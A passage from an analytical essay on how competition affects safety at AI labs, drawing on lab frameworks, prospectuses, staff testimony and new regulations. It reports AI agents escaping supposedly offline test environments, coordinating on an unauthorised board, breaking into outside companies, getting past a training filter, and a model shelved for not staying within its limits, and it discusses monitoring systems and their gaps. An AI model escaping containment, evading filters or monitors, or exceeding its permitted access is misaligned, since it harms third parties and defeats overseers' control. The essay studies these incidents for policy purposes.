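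Rush's complaint about classification was a version of this objection, which is a reasonable worry about any new design. The best protection is to let newcomers meet a standard by proving that their designs are safe, even if unfamiliar, and to have people with no stake in the market judge the proof. The chairman of the Coast Guard's investigation called for stronger oversight and "clear options for operators who are exploring new concepts", according to the BBC's *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report*. Such a route would not have satisfied an operator who refused all outside testing, but it would have made it harder for him to claim that the rules left no room for innovation.

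Antitrust law makes self-regulation fairer but also harder. King and Lenox note that it often limits companies' ability to punish a competitor for breaking a collective agreement, which is one reason the chemical association had so little control over its members. This was less of a problem for American nuclear utilities in INPO's early years, because most sold electricity in their own territories at regulated prices and gained little from another utility's closure. In a competitive industry, it is safer for members to share technical findings and leave penalties to a public regulator, whose decisions a company can challenge in court.

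## Competition and the cost of safety in AI labs

AI labs write most of their own safety rules, much as chemical companies did under Responsible Care. The common argument is harder to test on them than on airlines or oil companies because the industry is young and has had no accident on the scale of Bhopal or Chernobyl. Outsiders also depend on what the labs publish, one company's stock market prospectus, and what current and former staff say. Nearly all of this information concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, with much less available about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The lack of bad news from those three doesn't show that they are safe, just as a low injury rate didn't show that the Texas City refinery was safe.

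### What safety costs a lab

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune magazine then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to providing the 20%. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. The claim that OpenAI broke its promise is an allegation, because it rests on testimony and not on figures for what the team used. The allegation is fairly strong, since Leike was in a position to know and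 made part of it under his own name.

Anthropic has since published measurements of how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research during the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. The share was about 12% for research that AI carried out itself. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* explains that these figures tend to understate the safety share, because Anthropic counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic also warned that computing power is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people.

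OpenAI's 20% was a share of the computing power it had in 2023, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%. If a company's computing power doubled every year, 20% of its 2023 total would be only 2.5% of its 2026 total. Anthropic's figure covers a single week, so it doesn't show whether the share is rising or falling. According to the common argument, it should fall. Anthropic says it will publish such figures regularly, and a few years of them, checked by outsiders, would test that argument much better than any resignation letter.

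The evidence on testing time also comes mostly from testimony. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with several months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. Both sides therefore agree that testing got shorter. Settling their disagreement about whether it got worse would require a list of what testers missed under each timetable.

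Delays are the third cost. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model to improve security (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The claim is more believable because Shaya Zarkesh, a former employee and critic of Anthropic, credits the company in an open letter with delaying pretraining (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*). Neither account gives the length of the delay or its cost.

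### Safety rules that depend on rivals

A lab's safety framework is its published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Several frameworks let the lab relax or forgo safeguards if its rivals are less careful.

| Policy | What it allows | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lower its safeguards if a rival reaches the same level of capability without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
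| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Make its own safeguards depend on whether other labs adopt similar ones | No particular step |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, and stay on the protective side |
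| Anthropic, February 2026 | Keep developing where it once promised to pause, if it has no significant lead over its rivals | Publish reports on the risks of its models and a plan for its safety work |

Anthropic's last change drew the most criticism. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) describes the old promise as a pledge to stop developing models if the company failed to control their risks. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone. In Gan's race model, one lab slowing down alone still produced about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule, which suggests that Kaplan overstated a reasonable point.

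These clauses show that labs expect competition to affect their safeguards, but not that it already has. Their main danger is that one careless lab could lead all the others to lower their standards, and each lab decides for itself when a rival's conduct justifies doing so. The clauses also have some merit, because a pledge that a company would break under pressure protects nobody, and OpenAI's version at least requires a public announcement. Threatening to match a rival's shortcuts might even discourage the rival from taking them, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

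Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to partly replace the pledge, so their quality matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the February 2026 report's section on AI that automates research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. The Nimrod safety case had roughly the same flaw, but in this case a competent outsider read the argument and published its objections.

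Changes of this kind are the best evidence of drift at any of the labs, because they are in writing. Anthropic's framework began in September 2023 with commitments to pause. The company added an exception for rivals in 2024 and removed the commitments in 2026. Zarkesh describes a similar change in what the company was willing to build. By his account, Anthropic first doubted whether it should work on more capable models at all, then settled for staying near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually became comfortable working towards models that help build their successors.

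The limits on O-ring erosion changed in a similar way, but NASA's waivers were internal, while Anthropic announced its changes and gave reasons. Anthropic may also have learned that some of its early thresholds were badly chosen. The sequence of documents can look the same whether a company is revising its rules honestly or slowly giving in to pressure. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the company ever makes its rules stricter when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

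### Selling shares

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and OpenAI soon said it had filed papers too, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. The article also reports that OpenAI set one of its models to work on a famous mathematical problem after hearing rumours that Anthropic had already solved it, and that staff treated the result as a victory in a commercial race.

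In its draft prospectus, Anthropic comes close to stating the first two premises of the common argument. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that the company called safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. It did not say how much went to safety. The company also said that new models drive revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. It nonetheless said it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI.

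The version of Anthropic's prospectus published on 26 October devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 pages to them in its prospectus, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too fast for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It also regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release, and cannot guarantee that it will spot every capability it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If a dangerous ability came to light after release, the company might have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", according to a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

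A prospectus is better evidence of what managers think could happen than of how they run the company. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, observes that companies about to sell shares commonly list many risks. This protects them if investors later sue. The newsletter The State of AI, however, argues that a company is legally liable for what it tells investors, so its warnings in a prospectus mean more than they would in a blog post. Both points are right. The passages on the cost of safety deserve some weight because they make the shares slightly less attractive, and no lawyer would have required Anthropic to describe rapid releases as essential.

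Anthropic has plenty of money. By the end of June 2026 it had raised $141bn and still held about $131bn, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi. The company reported a loss of $80.7bn for the first half of the year, but most of that was an accounting charge caused by a rise in the value of its shares. Rose's finding that poor airlines have more accidents therefore doesn't apply. Anthropic looks more like Boeing in 2011, which had plenty of cash but was afraid of losing customers. thezvi also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets its models to improve their successors.

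That fear has some basis, because customers do switch providers. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8bn, which thezvi considers disappointing by the company's standards. The reasons given are that customers disliked several of its models, OpenAI's new model was impressive, Anthropic's data-retention rules put people off, and perhaps the time of year. Break-ins by both companies' models became public in the same quarter but are not among the reasons given. Anthropic seems to have lost more business to a weaker product than either company lost to a safety failure, much as passengers returned to the DC-10 within weeks.

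Idle time is also expensive. The company has agreed to pay about $475bn for computing power over the next decade, most of it under contracts it can't cancel, according to The New Republic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one arrangement, with SpaceX's AI business, will cost about $3.1bn a month once fully running. That is roughly $100m a day, a hundred times the daily cost of the operation at BP's Macondo well. Unlike an idle drilling rig, though, chips that aren't being used for training can be switched to serving customers.

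Ordinary shareholders will find it hard to force the founders to hurry, because the founders collectively hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on normal matters. This gives them less excuse than most chief executives have for putting growth first. They may still care about the share price, which also affects their employees' wealth and how cheaply the company can raise money. On 24 November the shares fell below their listing price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

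A listed company also has quarterly forecasts to meet. Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at firms that only just met theirs, and the same pressure could weaken safety testing at a lab that needs a new model on sale before the quarter ends. Researchers could check this in a few years by comparing release dates and testing times with the financial calendar. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7tn on expanding AI over five years, and investors will expect a return on all of it.

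### What the companies missed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, on hacking exercises. The test systems were supposed to be offline. The agents got out and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. METR investigated with OpenAI's permission and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

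Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests since April. In one case, a harmful software package ran on 15 outside systems, the Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet accessible by mistake.

| Date in 2026 | What went wrong | Who noticed | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | Anthropic, which disclosed it on 30 July | Stopped outside hacking tests, and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks |
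| Weeks before 11 July | OpenAI's agents took over part of its internal infrastructure | OpenAI, well after the event | Published details later, with its account of the July attack |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
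| 20 September | An OpenAI agent got past a filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot | OpenAI, which reported it within five days | Stopped that run and paused most other work with its most capable models |

The second row is the most worrying because the incident was a warning. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that the takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure came weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed the takeover, it could have stopped the tests in time. The takeover resembles the stuck valve at Davis-Besse eighteen months before Three Mile Island, except that the operators at Davis-Besse knew what had happened.

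"Drift" therefore doesn't quite describe the July attack. NASA's engineers saw the damaged O-rings, wrote them up and got used to them, but OpenAI's staff can't have got used to something they hadn't seen. Running more than a thousand agents without adequate monitoring and accidentally connecting a test to the internet are simpler failures. Complacency may have played a part at Anthropic, where researchers first took the Hugging Face attack as proof that their own approach was safer, according to the Hindustan Times article, but found out otherwise within days.

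Nothing published so far shows that anyone at either company skipped a check to save time or money. Haste is plausible, since both companies were preparing to sell shares and releasing models every few weeks, but people also misconfigure networks when they aren't in a hurry. The evidence about the 737 MAX's single sensor was similarly incomplete, because there was a motive but no document connected it to the decision.

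Both companies have since improved their monitoring, or at least described it better. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work on its main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring system checks every action before it goes ahead. Over a month, it blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. These figures don't measure how much bad behaviour the monitors miss, which is more important. Anthropic could estimate that only by planting bad behaviour and counting how often the monitors found it. OpenAI promised regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models and published the first six in September.

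OpenAI's record since it investigated the July Hugging Face attack is mixed. In September, an agent again escaped an environment that should have contained it. But this time the company detected the problem itself and told the public within days, whereas in July an outside victim had done so first. Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in on 9 September, so its first review had missed one.

### Pauses and what they cost

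The pauses are the strongest evidence against the common argument as it applies to AI labs. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. The Associated Press reported that both companies also suspended some tests until they had better monitoring (*Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development*, carried by Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

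The September pause was broader. OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the agent that had reached an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

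Neither company has given outsiders much idea of what this cost. Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate of the cost of a delay. If putting off every new model by two weeks set back all the company's growth by two weeks, quarterly revenue would be about 5%, or $0.9bn, lower at its third-quarter growth rate. That estimate is probably too high, because customers would keep paying for existing models and could use the computing power freed from training. Even so, $0.9bn is less than 1% of the cash Anthropic had in June. A rich lab can afford to pause for two weeks, but it fears that rivals will use the time to get ahead.

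The August pause is weak evidence of how a lab would behave if caution meant falling behind its competitors. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Both pauses also followed embarrassing incidents, so they may be only the first half of Reason's cycle of protection and production.

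Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is more impressive. OpenAI found the fault in its own tests, the model had done no reported harm outside the company, and a rival had just released a strong product. Thiokol's managers failed to make this kind of decision on the night before Challenger's launch. The delay may prove short, since by early November thezvi was already expecting a successor, GPT-6.2. A single case is also weak evidence of what usually happens, because outsiders seldom hear about a test result that a company decided to accept.

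Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but thezvi takes its prospectus to mean that it will slow down further only if the whole industry does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved enough of the safety problem to keep going at full speed "for much longer", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A lab leader who believes that and keeps going is either badly mistaken about their own interests or caught in something like the two-lab game.

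### What staff say

Staff have described competitive pressure in much the same terms as their employers. In July 2026 more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development, and said that no lab could step back by itself because of "intense competitive pressure". The letter is hard to dismiss as evidence that the pressure exists, but it is weaker evidence against the companies because OpenAI helped to draft it. Managers also have an interest in blaming competition, since it lets them present their choices as necessary.

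Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years working on the early stages of training there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he added that executives who sound measured in public express fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He told the Wall Street Journal that safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, The State of AI reports.

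Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). People seldom give up that much money for a view they don't hold, so his leaving shows that he was sincere, though not that he was right. He built models, so he may not have known much about how Anthropic decides whether one is safe.

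His resignation was unusual because senior people who stayed supported him in public, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to keep AI under control, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling AI more capable than people. It is a good sign about the company's culture that a current employee can write this under his own name. That sign was missing at OceanGate, and nobody at Morton Thiokol said anything similar in public before January 1986.

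Mills published the most serious allegations on 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models too powerful to control reliably in tests, and that staff were arguing about whether to release such models or even train new ones. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

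The sources were all anonymous, and not all of them worked at the companies. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, so two dozen people would be less than half of 1% of its workforce. They were presumably among the most worried, since contented employees have little reason to contact a reporter. But staff who own shares have a strong reason to keep quiet, and anonymity is the only protection many of them have. The fear about profit is a prediction, and the sources did not report that executives had already released a model they knew to be unsafe.

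Zarkesh, who signed his letter of 1 December, joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led the team that runs its research infrastructure, and left about three months before writing the letter. He argued that the company's good intentions are part of the problem. If Anthropic is the only lab that can be trusted to take care, then staying ahead is a moral duty, and staff can justify giving up a safety principle to keep the lead. This reasoning holds only while rivals look reckless, so it gives Anthropic a reason to think badly of them. He praised OpenAI for publishing figures on its models' training on 22 November, which labs normally guard closely, with no assurance that others would do the same.

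This is a form of competitive pressure that the race models only partly capture. In *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity makes a team take more risks because it hates to see a rival succeed. Zarkesh describes people who take more risks because they think a rival's success would be dangerous. The effect in the model is the same, but these people are much harder to dissuade. He can't prove that this is how decisions were made, and Anthropic declined to comment. But his account, unlike simple greed, explains why a company founded by people worried about safety has behaved so much like its competitors.

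Employees who left earlier gave vaguer accounts. According to Global News, Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but his letter covered many of the world's troubles. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that a former OpenAI safety employee called the company's safety culture broken and wanted Silicon Valley to learn from nuclear engineers and the aviation industry.

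Much of this testimony is about how dangerous AI is rather than how well a company handles the danger. A nuclear engineer can think reactors are very hazardous and still work at a careful plant. Apart from Leike's complaint about computing power and Zarkesh's about the changes to Anthropic's rules, few of the critics name a specific precaution that their employer gave up to keep pace. The Texas City workers were more useful witnesses because consultants had asked a thousand of them the same questions.

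Outsiders would learn more from a survey like the one Boeing gave its authorised representatives in 2016 than from another resignation. Each lab could ask everyone who tests its models whether they have felt undue pressure to approve one, and whether they would be afraid to report it. The embedded evaluators could run the survey every year and publish the results for all the labs together. It would then include the people who never talk to reporters, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would have to answer the same questions as the two companies whose staff have been speaking up.

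## Rules for AI labs and how far older regimes fit them

Almost every rule written specifically for frontier AI took effect less than two years ago. Nobody can yet compare labs' accident records before and after, so it is hard to test the fourth premise of the common argument, that outside rules do not offset the pressure to cut back on safety. The rules do show who would notice a breach and what the penalty would be.

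| Rule | Kind of regime | Who checks | Largest penalty | What it touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Safety case, required management system, some oversight of culture | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Documents, release decisions, staff reporting |
| California's SB 53 | Required management system | The state's emergency office receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | $1m per violation | Documents, staff reporting |
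| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Required management system | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | $1m, or $3m for a repeat | Documents, incident reports |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Self-regulation | An auditor and a committee of the company's board | None | Internal checks |
| California's general business and nuisance laws | Liability | The attorney general, after the event | $2,500 per violation, plus profits and court orders | Conduct |

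None of these rules limits how fast a lab may develop more capable models, although the European duties can delay a release. The maximum penalties differ greatly. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, a company would have an annual turnover of about $67bn. The European maximum would then be about $2bn, while the Californian maximum for one violation would equal about eight minutes' revenue. The Commission can also order a lab to withdraw a model from the European market, but that does not stop the lab from training the model or using it elsewhere.

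Some state bills address who audits or certifies AI labs. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 provided for state-approved private bodies to certify labs. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and let the public report their misconduct. Illinois' SB 315 also concerns audits. An auditor who depends on a lab for income has much the same conflict of interest as the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA, so it matters who chooses and pays the auditors.

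### Europe's code and "healthy risk culture"

The AI Act sets general duties, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet them. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but labs that don't sign must still obey the Act.

A lab that signs the EU's code of practice writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards each level requires. Before releasing a model, the lab works out how the model could cause large-scale harm and decides whether each risk is acceptable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the lab is supposed to release the model only if all the risks are acceptable. This process resembles a safety case, but the regulator has less control over the outcome. An oil platform in British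 waters may not operate until the regulator, HSE, has accepted its safety case, whereas a lab sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it must justify, and does not need the AI Office's approval to release a model.

The code does make drift easier to see. A lab has to review its framework at least once a year after releasing a model, record how and why it changed, and give the AI Office the full text of each new version within five working days. Nobody outside the shuttle programme received a comparable record when NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of O-ring erosion they would accept.

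The code also covers safety culture directly. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, give seven examples of signs of a "healthy risk culture". Five concern people who speak up:

- Staff can challenge decisions about risk.
- Anonymous surveys find that they are comfortable raising concerns.
- They use the internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports.
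- The company reminds them every year of its policy on protecting whistleblowers.
- It does not retaliate against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

The other two signs are leaders who explain the framework to staff, and incentives and independence for risk assessors that discourage excessive risk-taking.

This goes further than the NRC's statement on safety culture, which the agency cannot enforce, because labs use the code to show they obey the Act. But the seven signs are only examples, and staff may flatter their employer in the surveys, as staff elsewhere may when a licence depends on their answers. The list also leaves out whether anyone at the lab has delayed a release over a safety concern.

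Two related measures deal with power inside the company. At larger labs, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. The board must check whether the people responsible for risk get suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no minimum for these resources, so it would not have settled the dispute over the 20% of computing power that OpenAI promised its safety team, but the team's leaders could have cited the code.

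*How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) predicted that the code would push labs towards measurably safer practices. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, and a year later both had lost control of agents during tests. These incidents are only weak evidence against the code, because the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026.

A company could also adopt the language of a code like this without changing anything. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how easy this could be. It is a template written as if by an imaginary lab, based mainly on the code and partly on SB 53, and it includes a section on risk culture. The template could still save a small company a lot of work.

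### When the clock starts

Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Each period starts when the lab becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI did not trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until 20 July 2026, a week after the attack ended, so a report on 25 July would have met the five-day deadline.

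A lab with poor monitoring therefore has more time to report an incident than a lab with good monitoring. The code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to look for incidents, including in press reports and on social media. An inspector should ask how long each incident went unnoticed, since a long delay may be a worse sign than the incident.

### State laws and the White House Accord

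SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It mainly requires frontier model developers with revenue above $500m a year to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This makes a lab's own policy enforceable but also gives the lab a reason to promise less. Within two months of the law taking effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the reasons it gave concerned rivals, and nothing suggests that the law was the cause.

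SB 53 gives a lab 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, while New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, though a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it may not have had to be reported. A threshold this high excludes most of the near misses that regulators in other industries learn from.

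SB 53 also protects staff who report serious dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage risk. It might not cover a researcher such as Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early stages of training before he resigned from Anthropic.

The main federal measure is the White House Accord, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Gan describes its four layers: controls that monitor what a company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The accord has no penalties, companies can keep the audit results private, and in Gan's model it does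 not slow the race.

The accord is stronger than Responsible Care was in the 1990s, when chemical companies assessed themselves. But the nuclear operators' institute worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant. An auditor who finds a dangerous lab under the accord has no such regulator to report to, though the accord's text does suggest that governments might later write its steps into law.

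### California sues OpenAI

The biggest legal change since October came on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He brought two claims under older, general laws, one against unfair or deceptive business practices and the other against public nuisances. OpenAI had told his investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had made only 27 of those incidents public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 separately confirmed attacks on outsiders. No court has ruled on the claims.

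California Attorney General Rob Bonta blames "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety. This explanation could be circular, as in many inquiries that infer a bad culture from an accident. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* offers better evidence about the weeks before the attack. It alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of constant oversight, removed safeguards from the models it was testing, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Checking whether OpenAI is worse than its rivals would require counting incidents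 the same way at each lab.

The fines may be trivial. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the fines would total $400,000. A court could instead count each misled customer, for example, and reach a much larger sum. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, could matter far more than the fines.

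The lawsuit may also discourage candour. Under the European code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but in California the incidents that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators became part of the case against it. Other labs might decide it is safer to look less hard for incidents, much as TEPCO avoided safety improvements that could have been used against it in court. But part of Bonta's complaint is that OpenAI disclosed too little, so the case also gives labs a reason to publish. States could strengthen that reason by protecting prompt reports and reserving penalties for concealment.

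California has a large financial interest in the AI industry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366bn of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, which helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict of interest when it collected money from the oil companies it policed. California still sued OpenAI, perhaps partly because its attorney general is elected separately and does not write the budget. The attorney general's office is also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

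### Proposals for a common limit

Labs have begun to propose rules on the speed of AI development, which the laws leave out. Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, suggested placing outside evaluators in each lab, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other labs, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

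Evaluators alone do not slow a lab down, although in Fudenberg and Koh's model they make restraint easier to sustain. Their usefulness depends largely on whom they may tell about their findings. At Boeing, the authorised representatives who knew about the ten-second simulator test apparently never told the FAA. An evaluator who needs the lab's permission to report a result like that would be little better than those representatives.

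Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further on 22 November, proposing common limits on capability that no developer would cross until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour achieves a certain concrete milestone". This resembles the strategy of keeping pace with safety research in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that he wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, or small piece of text.

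If a model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

One advantage of perplexity is that a lab can measure it during training, before anyone uses the model. Labs would have to use the same test text and allow for differences in how their models divide text into tokens. A bigger problem is that a lab can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text, for example by training it further on particular tasks or giving it more computing power for each answer. Perplexity could then give false reassurance, as the falling injury rate did at Texas City. Pachocki proposed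 other measurements as well.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that the chief scientist specified neither a first limit nor a date. He warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, which leaves little time to agree on limits. Altman suggested using the standards meetings that the companies had already promised under the accord. He also wanted labs to agree on how to challenge one another's safety cases by the time they first use a new model.

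A voluntary limit would be fragile. Gan points out that if every lab obeys, nobody's place in the race changes, so a lab that secretly broke the limit would still gain an advantage. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may also break antitrust law. American guidance weighs the benefits of some joint standards against the harm to competition, which might allow a safety standard but not an agreement on prices. A law would avoid much of this difficulty and could carry penalties. The Democrats' large gains in the November midterm elections make one more likely, but Trump opposes broad restrictions.

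### Whether the leading labs would benefit

Critics have long accused the leading labs of asking for rules that would protect them from competitors. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025. A rule could do this, usually by imposing a fixed cost. If audits and paperwork cost every lab a hypothetical $20m a year, that would be 0.03% of revenue for a company with $67bn in revenue, but 4% for one with $500m. The established labs could also write standards around their own methods, as a member of the boiler committee did with his company's safety device.

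The reply is that labs want common rules because a lab that is careful alone would fall behind its rivals, as in the two-lab game. A request for such rules is therefore consistent with either motive, and a lab's stated reasons are poor evidence of which one it has. The burden that the proposed rule would place on the lab itself is better evidence.

By that test, Pachocki's limit is less suspicious than a duty to file documents. The leading lab would lose most, because it would reach the limit first and have to wait while the others caught up. OpenAI was offering to give up part of its lead if it was ahead on perplexity in November, but asking a rival to wait if it was behind. Outsiders cannot tell which without a figure for the limit and comparable measurements from other labs.

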